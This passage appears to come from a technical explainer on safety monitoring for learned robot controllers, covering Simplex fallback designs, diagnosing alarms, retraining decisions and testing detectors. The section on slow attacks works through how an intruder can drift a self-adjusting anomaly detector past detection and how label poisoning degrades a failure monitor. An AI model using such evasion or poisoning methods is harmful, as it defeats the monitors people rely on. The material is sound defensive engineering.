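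The second main test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood glucose, and a dose can't be removed once given. The most the fallback can do is switch off the pump. A state is therefore recoverable only if glucose would stay above 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off from that moment, so the decision module has to predict glucose well beyond the next step.

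Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained this network so it would make mistakes. Of the first 400 runs, 250 needed a handover, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. Tested alone from 1,000 starting states, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. Its average return rose from 824 to 2,402. A product that had passed its maker's tests would presumably gain less, because this network failed every test and had a lot of room to improve. The paper reports 61 updates, which is puzzling because 250 runs led to retraining and the design makes an update at every step under the fallback.

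All these results depend on a known model of the machine and full observation of its state. The decision module needs the model to predict the next step, and the adaptation module needs it to work out what the network's unused command would have done. If either prediction is wrong, the handover can come too late or the network can learn the wrong behavior. Phan and colleagues note that a machine with incomplete observations can often reconstruct its state from past data, but that doing so is error-prone. The rover's obstacles also stood still, whereas a delivery robot would have to predict how a pedestrian would have reacted to a command the robot never carried out.

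### How long the fallback should keep control

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied Simplex to a parcel robot on a pavement two metres wide. The robot had to stay within one metre of its planned path. Its fallback steers towards a point one metre ahead on the path and never exceeds half a metre per second.

To find the recoverable region, they simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths, nearly 1.2 million runs in all. Within the region they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The fallback needed up to 12.45 seconds to settle the robot back on the path, so they made that the *dwell time*, the minimum time the fallback must stay in control before the network can return.

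They then tested a fully trained network and one whose training they had cut short, on a simulated track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
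| Fallback alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |

Simplex kept both networks within the 1-metre limit, which neither managed alone. But on this track it was no faster than the fallback and strayed further from the path, so using the network brought no benefit. The long dwell time of 12.45 seconds is part of the reason. At the fallback's top speed, the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, and the track's straight sections are only 7.5 or 10 metres long. After a handover at a corner, the fallback can therefore stay in control for most of the next straight. The network was more useful on a gently curving track, with an average speed of 0.54 metres per second against the fallback's 0.50.

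The undertrained network's 0.94 metres is also well above the 0.681 metres that the simulations predicted, because their random paths didn't include such sharp corners. The robot stayed within its limit because the limit had enough margin to cover the difference. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a threshold calibrated by testing is not a formal guarantee, and this result is a good example.

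A minimum dwell time guards against a problem that is easy to overlook. Switching quickly between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable by itself, because each switch can start a new swing before the last one has died away. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a formula for a sufficient wait. Suppose that under any of the controllers, and ignoring outside disturbances, the machine's error after t steps is at most κρᵗ times its starting value. Here κ measures how far the error can grow at first, and ρ, which is below 1, how quickly it then shrinks. The dwell time τ has to satisfy

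τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

If κ is 3 and ρ is 0.9, τ must exceed 10.4 steps, so the machine should wait 11 steps between switches. Over 11 steps, the limit on the error is multiplied by 3 × 0.9¹¹, or 0.94, so it shrinks from one switch to the next. If the machine switches every five steps, the limit is multiplied by 1.77 each time and can grow without bound.

The formula requires every controller to be stable, which a tampered network may not be. Nakamura and colleagues also apply the waiting time to every switch, which a safety design can't do because the wait would leave a dangerous network in control. At ten steps a second, a wait of 11 steps would last 1.1 seconds, and the delivery robot would travel 1.4 metres in that time. The parcel robot's rule avoids this problem by delaying only the return to the network.

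Calculating a dwell time normally requires a model of the machine. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, show how to estimate the dwell time from data instead, with limits on the error. Their theory covers only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, so it does not apply to a robot among pedestrians.

A fixed wait can be needlessly long, since the robot may be back on its path after two seconds. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) bases the return on the machine's current state. It uses a function h that is positive in the recoverable region and falls towards zero at its edge. The fallback returns control to the network if h is at least its current rate of change multiplied by the time m steps take, and the machine will stay within its operating limits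 for that long. If h is changing by 0.4 a second, m is five and each step takes a tenth of a second, h must be at least 0.2. This is a rule of thumb, because the rate can change once the network is driving. A strict version would use the fastest possible rate, but might leave the fallback in control longer than the owner wants.

Phan and colleagues, like Damare and colleagues, say that the return rule doesn't affect safety, since the decision module keeps checking every command after the return. That is true if the recoverable region is correct. If the region is only approximate, as it was for the parcel robot, each return gives the network another chance to reach a state where the region is wrong. A longer dwell time then adds some safety by making returns less frequent.

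None of these rules depends on why the handover happened. If a robot's network weights had been altered, the network would regain control as soon as the robot had enough room, and would keep losing and regaining it. After an alarm for tampering or an unfamiliar scene, control must also not return to the network until a person or a further check has dealt with the cause.

The parcel robot's developers have since tried to reduce the time spent under the fallback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate recoverable regions for different conditions in advance, and the robot assembles the one that fits its current situation as it drives. The robot can also switch between several fallbacks, for example to recover sooner. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13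 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The developers report that the design kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and they tested it on a physical robot as well as in simulation.

### Choosing the first response

Simplex doesn't specify what the fallback does. Zheng and colleagues mention emergency braking, collision avoidance, a safe hover for a drone and driving at restricted speed. The table compares the main options for the seconds after an alarm. The points about the motorway and slow human reactions come from Ferreira and colleagues, and the other entries are inferences.

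| First response | Where it works | Where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A delivery robot on a wide pavement | On a motorway, on a crossing, or in the air |
| Continue slowly under a simple controller | A known route with working distance sensors | Where the hazard is one the simple controller can't detect |
| Hand over to a person | Slow problems, or a machine that has already stopped | Where somebody has to react within seconds |
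| Switch to a backup network | A fault confined to the first network or its processor | Where both networks make the same mistake |
| Roll back the weights | Altered or corrupted weights on a stationary machine | While moving with nothing else in control, or when the weights are not the cause |

Stopping is the usual choice because it is easy to build, but it is safe only if the machine stops in a safe place. An attacker who can trigger the alarm may also be able to choose that place. The artificial pancreas has no completely safe way to stop. Switching off the insulin pump prevents low glucose, but glucose rises if the pump stays off, and the test for a recoverable state does not check for high glucose.

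A person may make the best decision but is rarely the quickest to make one. If a remote operator needs ten seconds to study the camera image and take over, a robot moving at walking pace will travel 13 metres. A fallback should therefore slow or stop the robot before the operator takes over.

Unlike a simple controller, a backup network can keep the robot working normally. However, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant systems remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. A backup is more useful when the first network's processor has failed, or when the robot has confirmed that the backup's weights are intact.

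The robot needs another controller while rollback repairs its network. If loading and checking the factory weights took five seconds, the robot would travel more than 6 metres with no network in control. An older copy of the weights may also contain a fault that a later update fixed.

Some designs avoid a complete handover. A safety filter changes the network's command only as much as safety requires. Jäger and colleagues point out that the filter can switch on and off rapidly near a safety boundary, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the motors. Blending mixes the network's commands with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. The motion is smoother, but mixing two good commands can produce a bad one. If the network steers left around a lamp post and the fallback steers right, an equal mix drives straight into it. Zheng and colleagues suggest correcting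 individual commands for small violations and handing over completely for serious ones, which seems sensible as long as the machine records each correction.

The hardest part is often building the fallback. Ferreira and colleagues observe that many machines depend on learned vision to locate themselves and identify what surrounds them, so engineers struggle to design a simple controller that works without it. They think the problem deserves more attention. The delivery robot can brake using only its laser, but it can't use the laser to read a traffic light.

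The robot's maker can make up for some of this by having the robot check, before it leaves the kerb, that the fallback could finish the crossing alone. An 8-metre road takes about 6 seconds to cross at walking pace, but 16 seconds with a fallback limited to half a metre per second, like the parcel robot's. The robot should therefore set off only if the lights will allow it at least 16 seconds.

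## Diagnosing the alarm and deciding whether to retrain

Once the fallback controller has stopped the robot somewhere safe, its maker has to decide what to do with the data that triggered the alarm. If the robot met something new, such as a flooded street, its network needs to learn from those images. If somebody staged the scene or altered the network's weights, learning from the data could make the damage permanent. The anomaly score can't distinguish these cases, because a score of 4.7 could come from standing water, painted lines meant to mislead the camera, or a cracked lens.

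### Checks that separate the causes

The maker can rule out many causes by starting with the checks that are quickest and most conclusive.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely cause | What the check can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and software | The hash differs from the signed one | Tampering | Whether approved retraining produced bad weights |
| Sensors | The camera disagrees with the laser or a second camera | A broken sensor, or an attack on one sensor | Scenes that mislead every sensor, such as still water |
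| Other robots at the same place | Only this robot raises an alarm | A fault in this robot | Whether a scene that alarms every robot is natural or staged |
| Human review | A person finds signs of staging | An attack on the scene | Alterations too small to see |

Some of the data is still useful after a failed hash check. The altered network's commands are useless as training examples, but the camera images still show real streets unless the intruder falsified them too.

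Suppose the hash matches and the sensors give no clear answer. The maker estimates a 60% chance of something new in the street, a 35% chance of a fault in the robot's camera, and a 5% chance of a staged scene. A second robot then drives past. It would raise an alarm 90% of the time at a new or staged scene and 0.1% of the time otherwise. If it raises one, then by Bayes' rule the chance of a camera fault falls to less than 0.1%, the chance of something new rises to 92%, and the chance of staging rises to 8%. If it passes without an alarm, a camera fault becomes the most likely cause, at 84%.

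Either way, the odds that the scene is novel rather than staged stay at 12 to 1, because a second robot reacts the same way to both. Changing those odds requires outside evidence, such as a notice of a burst water main or a report from a person who goes to look. That person can also supply the right response to the scene. The reviewers' workload is manageable if the alarm threshold is strict. If each of a hundred robots raised one false alarm every 30 working days, reviewers would receive about five cases a day, including real events.

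Until the review is finished, the suspect data should be quarantined in a store that neither the retraining program nor the threshold calibration can read. The quarantine has to start before the alarm because of the detection delay. With CUSUM, a sensible starting point is the last window in which the total was zero. In the earlier ten-window example, that was window 5, the last one before the change, although the alarm came at window 10. If the hash check failed, the quarantine should go back to the last check that passed.

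### Slow attacks and poisoned data

An intruder who never causes an alarm can avoid quarantine. Many detectors adjust to gradual change by comparing each score with a running average of recent ones. Suppose the average moves 1% of the way towards each new score, and the robot raises an alarm when a score exceeds the average by 3.87, the threshold that caught 81% of events in the earlier example. An intruder who keeps the scores about 1 above the average raises the average by 0.01 per window. After 300 windows, or five hours, the average has risen by 3, and the detector catches fewer than 2% of the same events. The intruder would have set off 0.6 alarms on average during that time.

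The defence is a second detector whose reference changes only with approval. A CUSUM rule that compares the scores with those from approved normal days would raise an alarm after about 16 windows of this attack. A slower attack would only delay the alarm. Winter would also trigger it, so the alarm should prompt a review rather than an emergency stop.

Abnormal data can shift a baseline even without an attacker. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested a failure monitor for robot arms that adjusts its own alarm threshold. When the monitor adjusted the threshold after every attempt, the high scores of failed attempts pushed the threshold up, and it flagged only 29% of failures. Adjusting the threshold only after successful attempts raised this to 94%, but also raised false alarms from 0.5% to 8.2% of successful attempts, still within the 10% target. This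 defence depends on a trustworthy record of which attempts succeeded, so an intruder who can falsify that record can defeat it.

Retraining automatically after an alarm also lets anyone who can provoke alarms influence when the network learns and from which scenes. Anyone who can also influence the labels can teach it the wrong response. In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues reversed a random fifth of the success and failure labels that their monitor learned from. This lowered its ranking accuracy (the AUROC for failed against successful attempts) by between 0.006 and 0.038 on five sets of tasks. With correct labels, learning raised the AUROC by at most 0.051 in the same runs. Subtracting the losses from the gains shows that, on three of the five sets, a monitor with a fifth of its labels wrong would have done worse than one that never learned. An attacker could do more harm than these random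 errors by choosing which labels to corrupt.

The maker can limit the damage by capping the share of training images that come from any one street, day or robot. If no street supplies more than 2% of a training batch, somebody who stages scenes in one street controls at most 2% of the batch. The cap also limits how much the network can learn from a real flood in one street, so the maker may want to raise it for scenes that a person has verified. The maker can also train one version with the suspect data and one without, and have a person examine the scenes where they disagree. This comparison would miss a weakness that appears only in scenes nobody tests.

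### The patent's data filter

In some versions of the design from Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries, the data filter stores only input-output pairs that caused no triggering event. The company argues that retraining is more efficient when all the new data lie within the boundary conditions.

The filter keeps out obvious bad examples, such as an oven command that exceeds the temperature limit, but it also discards the examples the robot most needs for training. When the detector detects a flood, the flood images never reach the training set. The result is worse when the detector misses the flood, because a command to drive on at walking pace breaks no speed limit. The filter then stores the flood image with that command as an example of normal operation, and the next round of training teaches the network to drive into water.

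The stored outputs are the network's own, so they aren't correct labels even in normal operation. Training on them mostly teaches the network to repeat what it already does, including its mistakes. By contrast, the Neural Simplex design penalizes its network's dangerous commands, so the network learns from them.

A stricter version retrains at regular intervals, such as every day, week or month, but only if no triggering event occurred during the interval. With monthly retraining and 20 working days a month, a robot that averages one false alarm every 30 working days would skip about half of its retraining sessions because of false alarms. It would also skip retraining after any month in which the detector had detected something new. An intruder who stayed within the boundaries would not interrupt the schedule.

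Other versions store only sequences that the user has confirmed by voice, gesture or typing. A personal assistant can treat "good work" as a reward and "wrong result" as a penalty. The user's feedback adds a judgment from outside the network, but a customer who receives a hot meal can confirm only that it arrived, not whether the robot nearly hit somebody on the way.

A better filter for the delivery robot would quarantine all data from around an alarm instead of discarding them, release what a person has verified and labelled, and also send a random sample of ordinary windows for review. The random sample matters because confident mistakes such as the flood may raise no alarm.

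### Self-healing machine learning

*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) tries to automate the diagnosis. It calls most existing methods "reason-agnostic" because they retrain a model or restore an old one regardless of why its accuracy fell. In one example, a faulty sensor corrupts 80% of the labels in a single batch, and retraining on that batch would give worse results than doing nothing.

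The framework has four stages. In monitoring, the system estimates how likely it is that the model has got worse. In diagnosis, it assigns a probability to each possible reason. In adaptation, it proposes actions that suit those reasons, and in testing, it estimates the loss from each action and picks the one with the lowest. For a model that predicts diabetes, the system might assign a probability of 95% to bad data, 3% to concept drift and 2% to overfitting. It could then try removing impossible values, such as ages over 200, or adding combinations of variables, and keep whichever tests better.

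Rauba and colleagues measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy. The diabetes diagnosis has an entropy of about 0.3 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for three equally likely reasons. Low entropy shows only that the diagnosis is confident, because a system that gave 95% probability to the wrong reason would have the same entropy.

They built a version called H-LLM, in which an ordinary drift detector does the monitoring and a language model suggests reasons for the alarm and actions to take. In the main experiment, they simulated diabetes data, then suddenly changed how the disease depended on the patient's characteristics and corrupted some of the values at the same time. The table shows the prediction model's accuracy after these changes.

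| Corrupted values | No retraining | Retraining on new data | H-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of values in 2 columns | 44% | 70% | 93% |
| 5% of values in 8 columns | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| 1% of values in 3 columns | 43% | 77% | 95% |
| 20% of values in 3 columns | 46% | 61% | 70% |

Ordinary retraining helped because the relationship really had changed, but the retrained model also learned from the corrupted values. H-LLM's actions included removing the rows that looked corrupted and training on the rest. A robot's maker similarly wants to keep the new information and leave out the bad data. H-LLM's advantage over retraining shrank as the corruption spread.

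In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues multiplied some of the incoming values in five public datasets by a constant and delayed the labels. Retraining made almost no difference, whereas H-LLM identified the altered values and reversed the scaling. On poker hands, accuracy was 49% with retraining and 70% with H-LLM. The gain on airline data was smaller, from 54% to 56%.

The testing stage also makes false alarms less harmful. H-LLM carries out an action only if it tests better than doing nothing, so a needless alarm usually leaves the model unchanged. In the experiments, a more sensitive drift detector therefore gave higher accuracy after the drift. A robot's maker could start a diagnosis on weaker evidence than it would require for retraining.

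These experiments used tabular data with crude corruption and no attacker. H-LLM's diagnoses improved as the corruption became more obvious, but an attacker would try to keep it subtle. The testing stage also needs a representative sample of the new conditions. If that sample comes from the same poisoned data as the training set, the poisoned model will test well and the system will install it. The robot's maker needs test scenes that somebody collected and labelled independently of the alarm.

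*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) suggests a less demanding diagnostic for business forecasts. The owner fits a small "shadow" model to recent data and compares it with the model in use. If both predict badly, the fault may lie in the labels or the software that prepares the data. If the shadow model does much better, conditions have probably changed. The comparison has the same weakness as H-LLM's testing stage, because a shadow model trained on poisoned labels would also predict those labels well.

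Sometimes an existing network already suits the new conditions. *REPTILE* (Corradini, Loreti and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for heating and cooling a simulated room that should stay between 18 and 22 °C. When the controller forecasts that the temperature will leave this range, it evaluates its stored networks on current data and switches to the best one. It trains a new network only if none of the stored ones performs well enough. The delivery robot's maker could keep last winter's network to reuse in this way, which would avoid a round of training and reduce the robot's exposure to poisoned data.

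### When retraining is worth the cost

A correct diagnosis of drift doesn't by itself justify retraining. Katz's rule weighs costs much as the cost-based alarm threshold does. With churn cost as the cost of retraining needlessly and bias cost as the cost of keeping an outdated model, the owner should retrain if

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

In Katz's example, retraining costs roughly $1,000, which covers four hours of engineering at $150 an hour and an allowance for deployment problems. An outdated model costs $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. If it would stay outdated for ten days, the cost is $5,000, and a 20% chance that the shift is real is enough to justify retraining.

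Katz's rule assumes that retraining helps after a shift and wastes money otherwise. A machine that may be under attack needs another term, because learning from an attacker's data does harm. Let B be the benefit of retraining on real new data, H the harm from retraining on an attacker's data, and C the cost of retraining. Retraining pays if

P(novel) × B − P(attack) × H > C

In this example, B is $5,000, C is $1,000 and H is $50,000. After the second robot's alarm, there was a 92% chance that the scene was new and an 8% chance that it was staged, so the left side is $4,600 − $4,000, or $600. That is less than C, so the maker should wait. If the water company then confirms a burst main and the chance of staging falls to 1%, the left side rises to $4,450, which is more than C, and the maker should retrain. The review changes the decision even though it only raises the probability that the scene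 is new from 92% to 99%.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, plan over a longer period. They add up the cost of every retraining and every error, and look for the schedule with the lowest total. If each retraining costs c, each error costs e and the model makes N predictions per period, the trade-off depends on the ratio α = c/(eN). They prove that over T periods, the best schedule contains at most

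T − √(α/L)

retrainings, where L is the most that one period's newer training data can change the error rate.

Suppose retraining costs $5,000, and a month in which every prediction was wrong would cost $10,000, so α is 0.5. If training on data one month newer changes the error rate by at most one percentage point, L is 0.01, and the formula gives a maximum of four retrainings a year. The best number may be much lower. If the error rate rises by one point a month, never retraining costs $7,800 in extra errors over the year. Retraining once mid-year cuts that to $3,600 but adds $5,000, for a total of $8,600, so the owner should leave the model alone.

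An alarm triggered by drift doesn't depend on these costs. Regol and colleagues found that methods which retrain at every detected shift work well when retraining is cheap, but retrain far too often when it is expensive. Their own method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of future ones, using simple regression on the few past models a company has, usually 20 at most, and allows for uncertainty in the forecasts. In their tests, it beat the existing methods on seven datasets. It suits gradual change such as the onset of winter, but it can't predict a first flood from past error rates.

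How much harm an outdated model does also depends on what people ask it to do. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts a model as stale only to the extent that drift affects the queries it receives. In a test with an unchanging mix of queries, its method retrained far less often than when the mix changed. New road markings in a district the delivery robot never visits would not justify retraining, even if they appeared in data from the rest of the fleet.

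### Learning new conditions without forgetting old ones

A network that trains only on new data can lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A robot retrained only on flood images might handle water well but misjudge dry kerbs.

*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a website attack detector. The paper reports the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The original detector had learned three types of attack. The researchers introduced three new types, retrained the detector in two ways, and tested it on fresh data containing all six.

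| Test data | Original detector | Retrained on new data only | Retrained on old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three original types | 0.905 | Not reported | 0.817 |
| The three new types | 0.465 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| All six types | 0.596 | 0.695 | 0.811 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.814 for the last figure, but its results give 0.811. The two retrained detectors scored almost equally on the new types, so most of the advantage of keeping the old data probably comes from continuing to detect the original attacks. Even the combined training lowered the score on the original attacks from 0.905 to 0.817. Alboushy and colleagues suggest giving some types more weight in training, reserving a fixed share of each batch for old examples, and tracking each type separately.

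This system retrains its detector when the score falls below 90%. The retrained detector scores 0.811 on the full set of attacks, so by that measure it would immediately trigger retraining again. A trigger needs a limit on repeated attempts, or a target that retraining can reach. The scores may also overstate the detector's performance, because each type of attack came from a single recorded session, and one type made up 93% of the data for the new attacks.

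For the delivery robot, a small drop in average performance could hide a large drop at crossings. The maker should therefore keep separate test sets for crossings, kerbs, darkness and rain, and reject a new network that fails any of them. This also protects against some poisoned data.

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea et al., 2023) includes such a gate in a design for the US Navy, which wants to track activity on ships' decks by camera. The system keeps a reserve set of weights alongside a set that continues to learn. The learning set replaces the reserve only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the reserve either fails them or, optionally, performs worse than the learning set. A person must also approve the change, unless the operators have turned that requirement off. The system uses a separate test set to check for forgetting.

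The system's treatment of new data is riskier. It groups uncertain images for later learning but automatically adds confidently labelled ones to its training data. The robot's network classifies the flood as pavement with 95% confidence, so the system would add images of the flood with the wrong label.

Goodman and colleagues tested the design on images of handwritten digits that gradually rotated. Retraining made no significant difference in one set of trials, but in the other it kept the system accurate well beyond the angles it had first learned. They attribute the failure to faster change, but that may not be the whole explanation, because the failed trials rotated the digits by 10 degrees per step and the successful ones by 5 to 20. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

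### Updating the monitor and leaving the robot's network alone

A change in the robot's work can also make its failure monitor outdated. Jadhav and colleagues studied monitors for vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Their method, Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), updates only the monitor, not the policy, so it can improve failure warnings but can't prevent failures.

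The monitor is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations and gives each moment of an attempt a risk score. Its peak score decides whether it raises an alarm. SFF freezes all of this network except the last layer, whose weights θ it recalculates after every attempt. Apart from a small term that keeps the calculation stable, it minimises

weighted sum of (y − θᵀz)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here z is the output of the frozen layers, and y is 1 if the attempt failed and 0 if it succeeded. The second term pulls θ towards the original weights θ₀, so a few unusual outcomes can't change the monitor much. Older attempts count slightly less than recent ones.

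SFF adjusts the alarm threshold only after successful attempts. With a 10% target for false alarms, it increases the threshold by 0.045 if the successful attempt raised an alarm and decreases it by 0.005 if it didn't. These changes cancel out when one successful attempt in ten raises a false alarm.

Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded attempts by four policies on real robot arms. Partway through each sequence, the task or the version of the policy changed without warning. The table gives the ranking accuracy after the change, where 0.5 is chance.

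| Policy | Frozen monitor | Reset when a test detects drift | Reset at the true switch | Retraining every 20 attempts | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| All four, pooled | 0.536 | 0.543 | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.656 |

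The drift test fired only for SmolVLA, so the monitor that depended on it never changed for the other policies. The test needs 30 attempts as a reference, but only 15 came before each switch, so the reference included attempts made after the switch. SFF doesn't need to detect the switch. In the first ten attempts after the switch, SFF and the frozen monitor both scored 0.53. By attempts 21 to 30, SFF had reached 0.71, while the frozen monitor was at 0.51.

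Some of these comparisons are stronger evidence than others. For the three policies other than SmolVLA, Jadhav and colleagues specified in advance that they would compare SFF with the frozen monitor and the drift-triggered reset. They committed the SmolVLA protocol about two hours after opening the first result, and SmolVLA's SFF figure in the table comes from a later rerun. The pooled row and the comparisons with periodic retraining and with a reset at the true switch are exploratory, meaning the researchers planned them after they knew the main results.

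In simulation, SFF beat the frozen monitor by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five sets of tasks and showed no clear difference on the fifth. Resetting the monitor after detected drift gave worse results than leaving it frozen on all five. A reset discards everything the monitor has learned, and a few new attempts aren't enough to replace it. The false alarm rate stayed near the 10% target, except that it rose to between 19% and 37% when two changes happened together, such as dimmer light and recoloured objects.

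Constant updating lowers performance when the task stays the same. Before any switch, on the task each monitor had learned, SFF averaged 0.56 and the frozen monitor 0.62. An owner who knows when the task will change could keep the frozen monitor until then and start SFF at the switch. For a single π0 policy, the frozen monitor did as badly before the switch as after it, so part of SFF's gain came from improving a weak monitor.

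SFF also needs the outcome of each attempt. On the recorded attempts, losing half of the outcomes lowered its accuracy by 0.060, and receiving them five attempts late lowered it by 0.021. Stopping the machine at an alarm also hides whether the attempt would have failed, but accuracy hardly changed when the simulation stopped attempts at half of the alarms.

The recorded attempts provide no evidence about false alarms on real machines, because five calibration attempts were too few to set a 10% threshold. SFF has not yet run live on a robot, though it is light enough to, taking about 2 milliseconds per decision on one core of a small onboard computer. But a delivery robot would produce few failures for it to learn from. The simulated arms failed in at least 12% of attempts under every condition, while a robot that makes 20 trips a day and has one event in 50 days fails on about one trip in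 1,000. The robot's maker would have to pool outcomes across the fleet and check them before any monitor learned from them.

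## Testing the detector before relying on it

If a robot encounters only one triggering event in 50 working days, its maker has little to test a detector on. A month's trial on real streets would probably contain no events, so the maker could finish it without learning whether the detector works.

### What to measure

Four measures cover what the robot's owner cares about. The targets in the table are examples taken from the earlier calculations.

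| Measure | What to count | Example target |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per operating day | Each alarm with no event behind it | One in 30 working days |
| Share of events caught in time | Events with an alarm early enough for the response to work | 95% |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the event to the alarm, with missed events listed separately | 2.5 seconds for a flood |
| Outcome after recovery | Whether the robot stayed safe, got the right repair and returned to work | No injuries, and the right repair each time |

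Accuracy, the share of images or windows that the detector classifies correctly, can't replace these measures. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, accuracy misleads when one kind of input is much more common than the other. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 29,999 of the robot's 30,000 windows, an accuracy of 99.997%. A detector that caught 95% of events and raised false alarms in 0.1% of windows would have a lower accuracy, 99.9%.

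Accuracy per image also ignores timing. If water becomes visible from 4 metres away, the camera takes about 31 images before the robot reaches it, and only the first 25 come early enough for the robot to stop. Suppose one flagged image is enough to apply the brakes. A detector that flags only the first five images stops the robot in time, but it scores lower (16% of the 31 images correct) than a detector that flags only the last six (19%) and brakes too late to keep the robot out of the water.

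The outcome is harder to measure because the maker has to know what would have happened without the detector. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulator tests that replay the same drives with the monitor on and off to count the accidents it prevented and its needless interventions. They also cite three measures that Guérin and colleagues proposed: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. As a simplified example, suppose the maker stages 100 events in a simulator. The robot is harmed in 40 with the detector off and in 6 with it on, so the safety gain is 34 and the residual hazard is 6. If the robot completes 995 of 1,000 ordinary deliveries with the detector off and 980 with it on, the availability loss is 15 deliveries.

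Replaying recorded images through the network takes fewer resources than a full simulation, but it tends to overstate how well the machine performs. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study by Haq and colleagues in which simulation exposed several safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. Real streets also contain threats that nobody programmed into the simulator, so the maker needs both simulated and real trials.

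### How many days and events a test needs

Suppose the detector raises a false alarm in a fraction f of normal windows, and the windows are independent. The chance of n windows in a row without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than f, the maker needs a run so long that a detector with rate f would get through it only 5% of the time:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

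For a limit of one false alarm in 18,000 windows, n is about 54,000, or 90 working days without a single false alarm.

The same reasoning applies to events. A detector that catches 95% of events would catch 59 in a row about 4.8% of the time, so detecting 59 in a row shows a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. At the robot's natural rate, 59 events would take about 2,950 working days, or nearly 12 years, so the maker has to stage them.

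These are the shortest possible tests, and a good detector can fail them. A detector that catches 99% of events has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. A longer test that allows a few misses gives the same confidence, and a good detector is more likely to pass it.

| Failures allowed in each test | Working days of normal operation | Staged events | Chance that a 99% detector passes the event test |
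|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 142 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 189 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 233 | 153 | 93% |

The maker has to choose a row before the test starts. A maker who plans for 59 events, sees a miss and then extends the test to 93 gets two chances to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

All these numbers are valid only if the windows are independent, and a robot's windows are not. As with calibration, the maker can count whole days instead. Showing that at most one day in 30 has a false alarm takes 89 alarm-free days, almost the same as before. The days still have to be independent of one another and typical of later operation, so ninety days of summer provide no evidence about winter. A fleet of a hundred robots would record 54,000 windows in under a day, but they would all be recorded in the same weather.

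Staged events have the same problem. Driving through one puddle 59 times is closer to one test than to 59, so the maker should vary the depth, light, street and direction of approach. The result also applies only to the mixture of events in the test. If 50 of the 59 events are floods, the detector could pass even if it almost never detects altered weights. Showing 95% detection for each of the eight kinds of event in the earlier table would take 472 events, and some kinds, such as a lasting change in the neighbourhood, take days to stage.

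### Hidden novelties in the SAIL-ON programme

A maker can stage only events that somebody has thought of. The closest substitute for an unforeseen event is one that an outsider invents and keeps secret from the detector's designers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised large-scale tests of this kind. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised research in which the people developing a solution also create the novelty that tests it. "Novelty" here means any situation that breaks an assumption about the world, including a change in the rules of a game.

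DARPA's SAIL-ON program ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA chose ten teams to design AI agents and six to evaluate them, and put a firewall between the two groups (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to open-world AI*). The evaluators built programs that added novelties to tasks such as Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. Each trial began with normal examples. The evaluators then introduced a novelty at a point unknown to the agent, and recorded whether the agent noticed and how well it performed afterwards.

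Three of the measures concern detection:

- The share of correctly detected trials, in which the agent reports a novelty after it appears and not before.
- The number of examples between the novelty's appearance and its detection, averaged over correctly detected trials only.
- The share of trials with at least one false alarm before the novelty.

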